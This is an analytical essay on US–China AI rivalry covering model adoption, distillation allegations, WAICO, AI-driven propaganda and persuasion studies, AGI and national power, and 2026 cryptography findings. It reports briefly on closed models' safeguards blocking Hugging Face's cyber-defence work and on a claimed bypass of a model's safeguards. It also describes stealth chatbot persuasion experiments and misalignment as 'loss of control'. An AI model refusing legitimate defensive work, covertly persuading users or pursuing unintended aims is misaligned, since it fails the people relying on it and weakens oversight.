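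The main uncertainty is whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. Factory owners had to put up new buildings for electricity, while a company can start using a language model in an afternoon. If AI agents can do much of the work of fitting AI into a business, the delay Ding relies on could shrink from decades to years, and a lead in invention would matter more. Hospitals and armies will probably still change slowly, because much of the delay comes from regulations, training and habit.

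### Tian Ye on early advantage

Tian Ye, also at Renmin, gives a reason for hurrying that Ding does not. Tian (2024), in *走向整合的国际竞争理论构建* (Towards an integrated theory of international competition), argues that states compete over geography, technology and international institutions because all three have increasing returns (报酬递增). This means that each further unit of effort brings a larger gain than the last. Tian takes four causes from the economist Brian Arthur (p. 20):

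- **Fixed costs.** A large initial investment costs less per unit as output grows.
- **Coordination.** A product becomes more useful as suppliers and other users adapt to it.
- **Learning.** People improve with practice and build on what they already know.
- **Expectations.** Buyers choose what they think others will choose.

In technology, Tian puts most weight on coordination and learning (p. 21). Suppliers, engineers and institutions all follow the path set by the country with an early advantage, and the losing country becomes locked into it. Technical standards strengthen this lock-in (pp. 24–25). A company whose patents are part of a standard can collect fees from everyone who follows it and decide who gets a licence.

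Tian writes about early advantage in general and doesn't discuss users of AI models. Arthur's work helps to show when early users would matter. Suppose an American model is worth *a* to a buyer and a Chinese one *b*, and every existing user of a model adds a further *r* to its value, through extra tools, trained staff and advice. With *n*ᴀ American users and *n*ᴄ Chinese ones, the buyer chooses the Chinese model if

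*b* + *r* × *n*ᴄ > *a* + *r* × *n*ᴀ, which is the same as *n*ᴄ − *n*ᴀ > (*a* − *b*) / *r*.

A Chinese subsidy raises *b*, so China needs a smaller lead in users to win the next buyer. But if *r* is close to zero and the American model is better value, almost any lead will be too small, and rushing to sign up users will bring no lasting advantage.

For language models, *r* seems to be small. DeepSeek built its paid service to accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can often switch by changing a web address and a password. OpenAI, the early leader, had set the standard, as Tian would expect, but that standard made it easier for customers to leave. Switching costs are much higher for a hospital whose records, equipment and staff training all depend on one supplier. The surgical systems and driverless cars Di discusses are therefore better candidates for lock-in than the free language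 models.

Tian also accepts that latecomers can overtake leaders through disruptive innovation, which starts a new path (pp. 21–22), and thinks rising states have their best chance in new areas of rule-making such as AI. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it can attribute a leader's continued lead to lock-in and the loss of that lead to disruption.

### DeepSeek and the adoption of Chinese models

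DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025 under a licence that let anyone use it commercially. OpenAI had shown o1, the first widely known reasoning model, four months earlier. DeepSeek charged 2.19 dollars for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged 60 dollars for o1. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars of market value in one day.

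Chinese models then spread quickly among programmers. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that models from Chinese developers made up about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with about 16% for American developers. Sureka, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that by early June 2026 Chinese models held four of the top five places on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models. Sureka also put the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at about a sixtieth of Anthropic's.

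Neither figure measures what Di cares about. Software often downloads the same model repeatedly, and the download count doesn't show where or why a model was downloaded. OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices and switch often, so its rankings probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. The rankings also suggest that *r* is small, since customers who moved to DeepSeek for its price can leave for a lower one.

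Chinese models still lag by some months, though García Herrero writes that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, came close to the leading models in 2026 at a fraction of the price. In June CEPA, a Washington research institute, expected Chinese systems to match Anthropic's Fable 5 within months. Even if they do, American companies will have moved on to newer models. The lag hardly matters for many uses, such as summarising a clinic's patient notes, where an older model is good enough, but it matters a great deal to anyone defending a computer network against an attacker who has the latest model.

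American policy gave foreign buyers another reason to look at Chinese models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The order applied to every country and to foreigners inside the United States. It came after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 entirely. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the action arbitrary and abrupt, and said it showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own programme to export American AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, also saw the order as a blow to that programme.

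The restriction was brief, but it showed that Washington could use models as a chokepoint, as it does chips. Lutnick soon suggested privileged access for "trusted partners", according to CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor*. Washington could withdraw that access, whereas nobody can recall an open model that a foreign ministry has already downloaded. This is a better argument for open models than price, and it applies to rich countries as well as poor ones. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his staff had tried to use closed American models against a cyberattack, but the models' safeguards had blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

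### The dispute over distillation

The American government instead attributes the quality and price of Chinese models to distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student gains much of the teacher's skill at a small part of the cost.

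Companies routinely distill their own models. Along with R1, DeepSeek published six small models, which it made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1's help. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict this, although distillation is not in itself illegal.

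On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies also say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than saying it ordered them.

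The agencies allege that the companies sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that hid who was asking, and through grey-market proxies, known as "transfer stations", that bypassed geographical limits. They say teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, software switched routes when an American company blocked one, and the Chinese companies checked the answers for signs of countermeasures. The companies also allegedly tried to extract the American models' step-by-step reasoning, which teaches a student model more than the answer alone.

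Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. Distillation is standard, but that doesn't answer the charge about proxies and broken terms of use. DeepSeek had already answered part of the accusation in comments published with a *Nature* article in September 2025. Its researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but accepted that the underlying model had been trained on web pages containing AI-written text.

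Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One American official said Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three were anonymous, and both sides have something to gain, since the official's version justifies tighter controls and the other protects the companies' reputation.

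Even 100 billion tokens of output from American models would have been less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. But a small amount of the right material can have a large effect late in training, as DeepSeek's own six small models show. Distillation doesn't explain well how DeepSeek trained V3 on so few chips, which depended on engineering methods that the company published and others have since used. Distillation therefore seems to have been one factor among several, though possibly a large one.

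A better test may come as American companies block these requests more effectively. If distillation is the main reason China has kept up, the gap should then widen. Michael Parekh's estimate of a nine-month American lead fits this, though the lead could have widened for other reasons. A wider gap would also hurt Di's plan. The three agencies say that distillation makes Chinese models quicker and cheaper to develop, so part of the price revolution may rest on research that American companies paid for.

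### What China offers developing countries

Government contracts are better evidence for Di's plan than downloads, because governments change suppliers slowly. The record is mixed. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system using Huawei chips and DeepSeek's model, but her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. That November, Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after basing earlier versions on American models. Singapore is a rich country that wanted a good free model, so its choice shows the appeal of Qwen more than the effect of subsidies or diplomatic pressure.

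China has put more effort into diplomacy. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI that is "people-centered" and fair to all countries, according to a summary by Fudan University's president in People's Daily (*Jin Li*, 2026). The two principles that matter most to developing countries are that each state should decide for itself how to use AI, and that AI should be a global public good under the United Nations. In 2024, a Chinese-led UN resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity gained more than 140 co-sponsors.

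Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi Jinping took the idea to a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November. No country had publicly joined before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Twenty-nine signed that day and eight more two weeks later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists them:

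| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
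| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Xinhua reported that there were 38 founding members by 9 November and that China had become the first to ratify the agreement. India has not joined, nor has any major Western democracy. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half the world's population, but their national populations add up to about 40%. China accounts for more than two-fifths of that total.

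Caixin Global notes that WAICO is outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. A council takes its decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Its priorities are training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with buyers, and supporting the UN's work. Matching suppliers with buyers could become a sales channel for the complete systems that Di wants China to export. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards.

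Experts disagree about how much WAICO matters. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that it could make state control of information seem normal by training officials and building networks among governments. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, saw it mostly as a way to group projects that China already ran with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through models and equipment than through documents. The evidence so far favours Blablová. At the launch, Xi offered training courses, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system, which are useful but which China could provide without a new organisation.

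Ten of WAICO's first 29 signatories were African, although several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise dismissed it as an exercise in optics with few African members. They also underestimated how much developing countries want access to AI. When the UN asked for views before its July 2026 meeting on AI governance, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, later warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". An organisation that promises access will appeal to such governments even if it delivers slowly.

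But joining WAICO doesn't commit a country to China's side. In late June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Three weeks later its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If other governments also join both groups, and use American models for some work and Chinese ones for the rest, Di's land grab will win China many customers but lock in few of them.

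## Generative AI and cognitive warfare

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it to write propaganda, and its developer can't stop them. Chinese scholars usually discuss this danger as part of cognitive warfare (认知战), attempts to weaken an opponent by changing what its people and leaders believe and how they decide. Cai Cuihong treats competition over narratives as one part of the rivalry between China and the United States. Jia and Wang go further and describe cognitive warfare as the main way generative AI affects international security.

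The argument that generative AI matters in cognitive warfare depends on three claims that writers often conflate: AI can persuade individuals, states use it for that purpose, and their attempts change relations between states. Large experiments show that AI can persuade people, at least when they agree to talk with it. The evidence that states are trying to use it this way is very strong, but hardly anyone has tested whether these attempts change relations between states.

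### Jia and Wang's argument

Jia Zifang, of China Foreign Affairs University, and Wang Dong, of Peking University, think earlier studies were too quick to conclude that better technology makes states stronger (p. 83). They chose to study cognitive warfare because it is the activity that needs the most information, and generative AI is best at producing information quickly and cheaply. In their account, the technology affects security through two intermediate variables, the effectiveness and character of cognitive warfare.

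Generative AI makes propaganda more effective because it makes it faster to produce. People tend to believe what they hear often, trust first impressions and follow the crowd (p. 86). Propagandists have always exploited these habits, but a professional needed hours or days to make one article or video (p. 87). A language model can do this in minutes, and it can draw on the history, politics and everyday language of the audience (p. 88).

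Generative AI changes cognitive warfare in two ways. First, messages evolve much as living things do (pp. 90–91). An attacker releases thousands of variants, most of them disappear, and the few that suit a particular nationality or class keep spreading, although no one designed them for that audience. Second, false and worthless material pollutes the sources people rely on for years (pp. 91–94). Jia and Wang base their conclusion about deeper division and a higher risk of conflict on these changes.

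Their examples are one-sided. The United States is the attacker in nearly all of them, and they dismiss Western reports of Chinese cognitive warfare as false countercharges (p. 85). They even count calling Russia an "aggressor" in Ukraine as a Western operation (p. 90), although Russia did invade. If an accurate statement can be an act of cognitive warfare, so can almost any criticism of a government. But the mechanism they describe doesn't depend on who uses it, so it can be tested on operations from any country.

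### Experiments on persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up on GPT-4o a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

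Some of the results fit Jia and Wang's account well. Extra training raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger OpenAI model. A poor government or a private group could therefore run a persuasive system on modest equipment. Jia and Wang also expect attackers to gain from detailed profiles of their audiences (p. 91), but information about each participant added less than half a point. Conversations full of factual claims were the most persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

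Most propaganda is one-way, and a 200-word message written by AI moved opinion by only about 7 points, compared with roughly 10 for a conversation with the same model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that four chatbots each changed views on immigration more than a human advocate did in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Unlike the video, the chatbots could answer objections, so the comparison doesn't show that machines argue better than people.

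All these participants had agreed to take part in a study that put a political argument in front of them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opening. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of normal use, they divided the participants at random into three groups:

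- **Hidden persuasion.** For eight weeks the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- **Open persuasion.** Users had an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, followed by one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.
- **Control.** Users had only the ordinary chatbot, followed by a conversation about autumn.

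Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point. In a vote on the policy, the estimated shifts would have been 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, though the 1-point shift was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in the group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for those who received the argument because of the experiment.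 This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the brief mentions had little effect even on people who received the argument.

Velez and colleagues' findings count against Jia and Wang's expectation that hidden, repeated messages will gradually change how people see the world. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings for hidden arguments received more than twice as many of them as users with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. Users in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that trained its model to persuade, or pushed harder, might do better. The study also tested only one fairly obscure issue, and the participants knew they were in a study.

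### State operations and their reach

The most detailed evidence about China comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In October 2025 a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators then found matching hashtags and cartoons online. Other reports from this user described 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, and experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models on the teams' own computers.

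Judging by the user's own figures, most of this work seems to have been wasted. One unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The teams claimed more success at harassing Chinese dissidents. They circulated a fake obituary of one and posed as American immigration officials to frighten another. According to the user, some targets posted less or gave up. Frightening a critic into silence doesn't require changing anyone's beliefs, so it falls outside Jia and Wang's account of how cognitive warfare works.

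The United States also runs such operations. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) quotes a paper in which Special Operations Command sought AI tools to influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* (2026) describes La Tilde, a news site with AI-made illustrations and some articles that a detection program classified as machine-written. A defence official said the site served American special forces in the region. The site discloses its US government funding on a page that few readers will open.

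In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) identified seven more news sites linked to the Pentagon. One of them, Entorno Diario, was aimed at readers in Latin America, and about 70% of its recovered articles mentioned China, never favourably. Most of its facts were correct, but the slant came from the choice of stories and from placing unrelated events side by side. One article, for example, connected a murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delays in building a hospital.

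The table compares these sites with four campaigns that OpenAI investigated. OpenAI described two of them in its later reports, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Operation | Origin | Known use of AI | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi, 2025 | Chinese law enforcement | Progress reports and some cartoons | At most 4 views for videos on one YouTube channel and 108 for a cartoon |
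| Posts against American data centres and tariffs | China | Comments and images | Little or no response to most posts |
| "Fish Food" | Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network | Batches of comments in several languages | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch |
| "International Burke Institute", a fake research institute | Russia | Promotional posts and logos | Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each |
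| Seven news sites | Pentagon-linked contractor | An AI newsreader on at least one site | Over 67 million views on X |

View counts can include the same user many times and don't show that anyone read or believed the posts, but these limitations can't explain differences this large. The American sites had by far the most views, which were apparently bought. Entorno Diario's Spanish account on X averaged about 250,000 views a post, while its English account, with similar material, averaged 18. DiResta had to infer the purchases on X from patterns like this, but Google's records show that the contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, advertised all seven sites.

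Jia and Wang are therefore right that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but a lack of audience, not the cost of production, held most of these campaigns back. A government can reach an audience by buying advertisements or using popular accounts. Posting in volume can even be a handicap. *More sophistication, less slop*, an analysis of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X by the contractor Two Six Technologies, finds that they use AI for pictures and translations, partly to stand out from other machine-made material and escape automatic detection.

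The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found AI tools in one in four. It attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and warned that its sample doesn't represent all such activity. The count shows that AI has become a routine tool, but it includes incidents that reached no one, such as fake news sites without visitors.

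Published cases may also understate the problem. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT but not what a Chinese police unit does with Qwen on its own machines, and an operation that fooled everyone would not appear in any report. The United States has weakened its own ability to find such operations. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes a year of cuts to the staff and centres that tracked foreign influence operations.

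### Evolving messages and lasting pollution

For messages to evolve as Jia and Wang describe, the better-worded ones have to spread further. In the Fish Food operation, six X accounts posted comments that ChatGPT had written from a single prompt. The most-viewed account had over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed had 827. When an account's follower count determines how far a message spreads, an attacker learns little about which wording works.

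Deliberate selection works better. In one of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model write at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This made open models about 2.3 points more persuasive on average, but helped the leading companies' models much less. The second model was trained on more than 56,000 conversations in which people reported their opinions. A government could collect such data through surveys, but it would then be selecting messages deliberately, whereas Jia and Wang expect them to evolve without guidance.

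Their evidence for lasting pollution shows only that AI can produce the material. In February 2025 they had DeepSeek's R1 write ten false reports of evidence for alien life, with invented data and interviews (pp. 92–93). They responsibly didn't publish the reports online, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have believed them. They also cite two Chinese researchers who asked ChatGPT to summarise 173 American foreign policy actions and found that it made the United States look more justified than the record did (pp. 93–94). This finding shows a slant in one company's product, but not that anyone intended it or that it changed readers' opinions.

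Information pollution does occur in short bursts. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, false footage of explosions in Tel Aviv and burning American warships filled social media, according to Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*. AI had made some of it, and the rest came from older wars and video games. In *深度伪造与国际政治的新图像时代*, a study of deepfakes and international politics, Zhang and Xiao (2025) are more cautious than Jia and Wang about what such images achieve, noting that technical difficulty, social conditions and the target's precautions still limit deepfakes. In March 2022, hackers put a fake video on Ukrainian television in which Volodymyr Zelensky announced Ukraine's surrender, but Ukraine kept fighting.

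The longer-term danger may lie in chatbots. Jia and Wang warn that models trained on a polluted web will reproduce its content (p. 93), and the EEAS says that operators now flood the internet with false stories so that models will repeat them. This could give operators the audiences they lack, because people ask chatbots questions and often trust the answers. To show that the damage lasts for years, researchers would have to follow the same false stories through several generations of models, but chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022.

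### Effects on relations between states

Jia and Wang describe three ways in which cognitive warfare could lead to conflict. Whoever shapes the first impression has an advantage, so governments are tempted to attack first (pp. 97–98). Constant talk of foreign threats can drown out calmer voices until leaders overreact to ordinary changes in power, which makes the prediction of conflict come true (pp. 98–99). Outsiders can also stir up unrest in fragile countries and draw larger powers in (p. 99).

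The experiments weaken the argument about first impressions. More than half of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o disappeared within a month, and the open conversations about basic income moved people away from views they already held. A government whose message comes second can therefore win back some of the people it has lost. The danger to fragile countries is more plausible. A user in the Fish Food operation asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, and outlined a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming protests. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out these plans.

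The self-fulfilling prophecy is the most important of the three and the hardest to test, because hostile governments produce more propaganda whether or not it has any effect. Yang Nan's (2025) study of American and Russian information warfare, *人工智能时代的国家信息战*, treats information warfare as one expression of the two countries' underlying rivalry. The Takaichi case fits this view better than Jia and Wang's. Takaichi's suggestion that Japan might use force if China attacked Taiwan, rather than videos with four views, caused the sharp deterioration in relations between China and Japan in November 2025.

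Propaganda that persuades nobody can still harm relations if the target discovers it, a possibility Jia and Wang do not consider. The EEAS recommends sanctions and police action against the people and companies behind foreign manipulation. In the foreword to its report, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes that "we know who our enemies are". In China, Mo Shengkai of the University of International Relations argues in *AI Is Reshaping International Politics* (2026) that AI has made "cognitive defense" a critical part of national security. If both sides treat foreign messages as attacks, they may become more hostile even though few of the messages persuade anyone.

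So far this has not stopped the two largest AI powers from talking. In May 2026, three months after OpenAI described the Chinese police operation, Xi and Trump agreed to hold government talks on AI. The next month, the Tsinghua centre CISS marked the decision with a collection of essays, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). One of the essays discusses how China and the United States could cooperate against AI disinformation.

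## How AGI could become national power

The Chinese police unit that planned the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had capable AI models but reached hardly any viewers. A country that builds AGI could likewise struggle to turn its ability into influence. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence policy research institute, Jacob Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant.

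Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, military strength or influence. The system would have to do specific, worthwhile jobs more cost-effectively than the alternatives. An AGI that drafted contracts for twice a lawyer's fee would be a great scientific achievement but would add almost nothing to national power. Stokes thinks the conversion might not work at all in some cases. His argument is close to Jeffrey Ding's theory that the gains from a technology go to the country that uses it most widely, though Ding is mainly concerned with economic growth.

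Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without predicting when it will arrive, and offers "informed speculation" about the consequences. The argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that assumption, but much of it also applies to today's general AI, so parts of it can be checked.

### Five routes from AGI to power

Stokes lists five mechanisms that could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, military capability, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Stokes also looks for limits to each, to correct a debate that "often veers into the fantastical".

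Economic growth is the easiest effect to quantify. Suppose two countries have equal economies, and AGI lets one grow 6% a year while the other grows 3%. After ten years, the faster economy is 1.06^10 = 1.79 times its original size and the slower one is 1.03^10 = 1.34 times, so the faster one is a third larger. It would take about 24 years to become twice the size of the other. A one-third lead is large, but the American economy already exceeds China's by more than that at official exchange rates, and the United States still can't dictate to China.

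The result depends on how long the difference in growth lasts. If the slower country copies the technology after five years and then also grows at 6%, the leader stays about 15% ahead. RAND calls a lead that keeps growing a "decisive economic advantage." This happens when better AI leads to wider use, the proceeds pay for further improvements, and the leader repeats this cycle faster than its followers can.

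Such a loop can stall on work that AI does not speed up. Suppose AGI does half of an economy's work ten times as fast, while the other half, such as construction and nursing, continues at its old pace. If the two halves depend on each other, the same output takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 55% of the original time, so the economy can produce about 1.8 times as much, equivalent to ten years of 6% annual growth. Even an infinitely fast AGI could only double output. Robots might remove this limit, but they would have to be manufactured first.

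The investment also has to pay for itself. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced 650 billion dollars of AI spending for this year, equal to about 2% of American output. If customers don't pay enough to cover it, the money would have done more for American strength elsewhere. Growth also doesn't automatically become military strength. In the example above, if the faster-growing country spends 3% of its output on its armed forces and its rival spends 4%, their military budgets are almost equal after ten years.

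AGI could give a country influence over information even if covert propaganda still struggles to find an audience. If most of the world asked one country's system for news, medical advice and help with homework, its developer would have a say in what billions of people read. But governments can block a foreign service, as China does with ChatGPT, and customers can switch to an open model. Stokes recommends that Washington offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, without unnecessary limits on their own choices. That promise will be hard to believe after June 2026, when the Commerce Department abruptly restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models.

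The limits on military capability are largely physical. AGI might design a better submarine in a week, but a shipyard would still need years to build it, and a nuclear-armed opponent could still retaliate. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Antonio Max (2025) also describes an institutional obstacle. Max contrasts commercial systems, which companies design to handle whatever millions of customers ask, with state systems, which have to be robust, secure and predictable. The secure data that state systems need are scarce. The division is less clear in practice, since American agencies already run versions of commercial models on classified networks. Max accepts that advances spread between the two as people change jobs and governments copy or steal what companies have built. Advances can reach a rival's armed forces in the same ways, so a military lead that starts in a commercial laboratory may be short.

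Loss of control could make the country that builds AGI weaker. Stokes uses the term to mean large-scale misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend. *National Power After AI*, an older CSET report, made a related point about less capable systems. It argued that the side using the most AI soonest does not necessarily win, because adopting AI can bring new vulnerabilities, costs and accidents. Slow adoption therefore offers some protection. A system not connected to the power grid or the armed forces has fewer ways to damage them, though it also contributes less. A serious accident might also spread beyond the country's borders and harm its rival.

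The political effects are probably the hardest to forecast. Stokes fears that social cohesion will deteriorate at home and abroad, and recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society. If AGI put millions of Americans out of work while a few companies collected the profits, voters might well stop the construction of data centres, which would end the extra growth. A government that shared the gains could instead become stronger. China's leaders can suppress protest more easily, but they would have to worry about any company or faction that controlled a system more capable than their own officials.

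### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

The best recent test of the conversion argument comes from codebreaking. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered mathematical weaknesses in part of the cryptography that keeps internet traffic secure. Because the weaknesses are mathematical, someone else could in principle have found them years earlier.

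Much of this cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the most common systems, uses the product of two huge prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. Someone who had one could read other people's messages or impersonate a bank's website. Cryptographers expect that future quantum computers, which use quantum mechanics to do some calculations much faster, will be able to recover the primes. They have therefore designed replacements based on different mathematics, known as post-quantum cryptography.

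The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and have not disclosed the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact discovery dates. Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described attacks on HAWK, a new signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic also published papers on a theoretical attack against post-quantum algorithms. The attack would need a quantum computer that does not yet exist, and the papers are unrelated to the secret findings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure process "messy and confusing"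 and attributes the week's dire speculation online to the lack of details about the secret findings.

Governments reacted by telling people to repair their systems:

- **United States.** On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, issued a statement with two other agencies. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, its guidance also told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods.
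- **Britain.** The National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and expected it to remain "the domain of national security", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Britain kept its deadline of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.
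- **China.** There is no public sign that Washington told Beijing anything in advance. In *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, Hu Dingkun (2026) worked from the wording of the American statements. Because they used the plurals "companies" and "discoveries", Hu concluded that several firms had found several things. Hu also quoted the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that everything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was affected. The *Financial Times*, however, reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

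For the United States to gain intelligence from the discovery, the attack must work on real messages at a cost the NSA can afford, and valuable targets must still be using the old algorithms. The public warning makes their continued use less likely, because China can read it and change its algorithms too. That change would not protect messages American agencies have already intercepted. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA warns that America's adversaries are storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and the NSA probably does the same. If it is already reading Chinese messages, outsiders will not know for years.

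The defensive advantage is easier to see. American agencies and the largest American technology companies understood the problem before almost everyone else. The United States published its main post-quantum standards in 2024, while China was still testing proposals for its own in late 2026. The American standards are public, so Chinese companies could use them, but Beijing may not trust them. Even so, the American lead in defence will take years to improve security. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, expects the switch to be expensive and disruptive, and expects small firms that keep critical data on their own networks to struggle.

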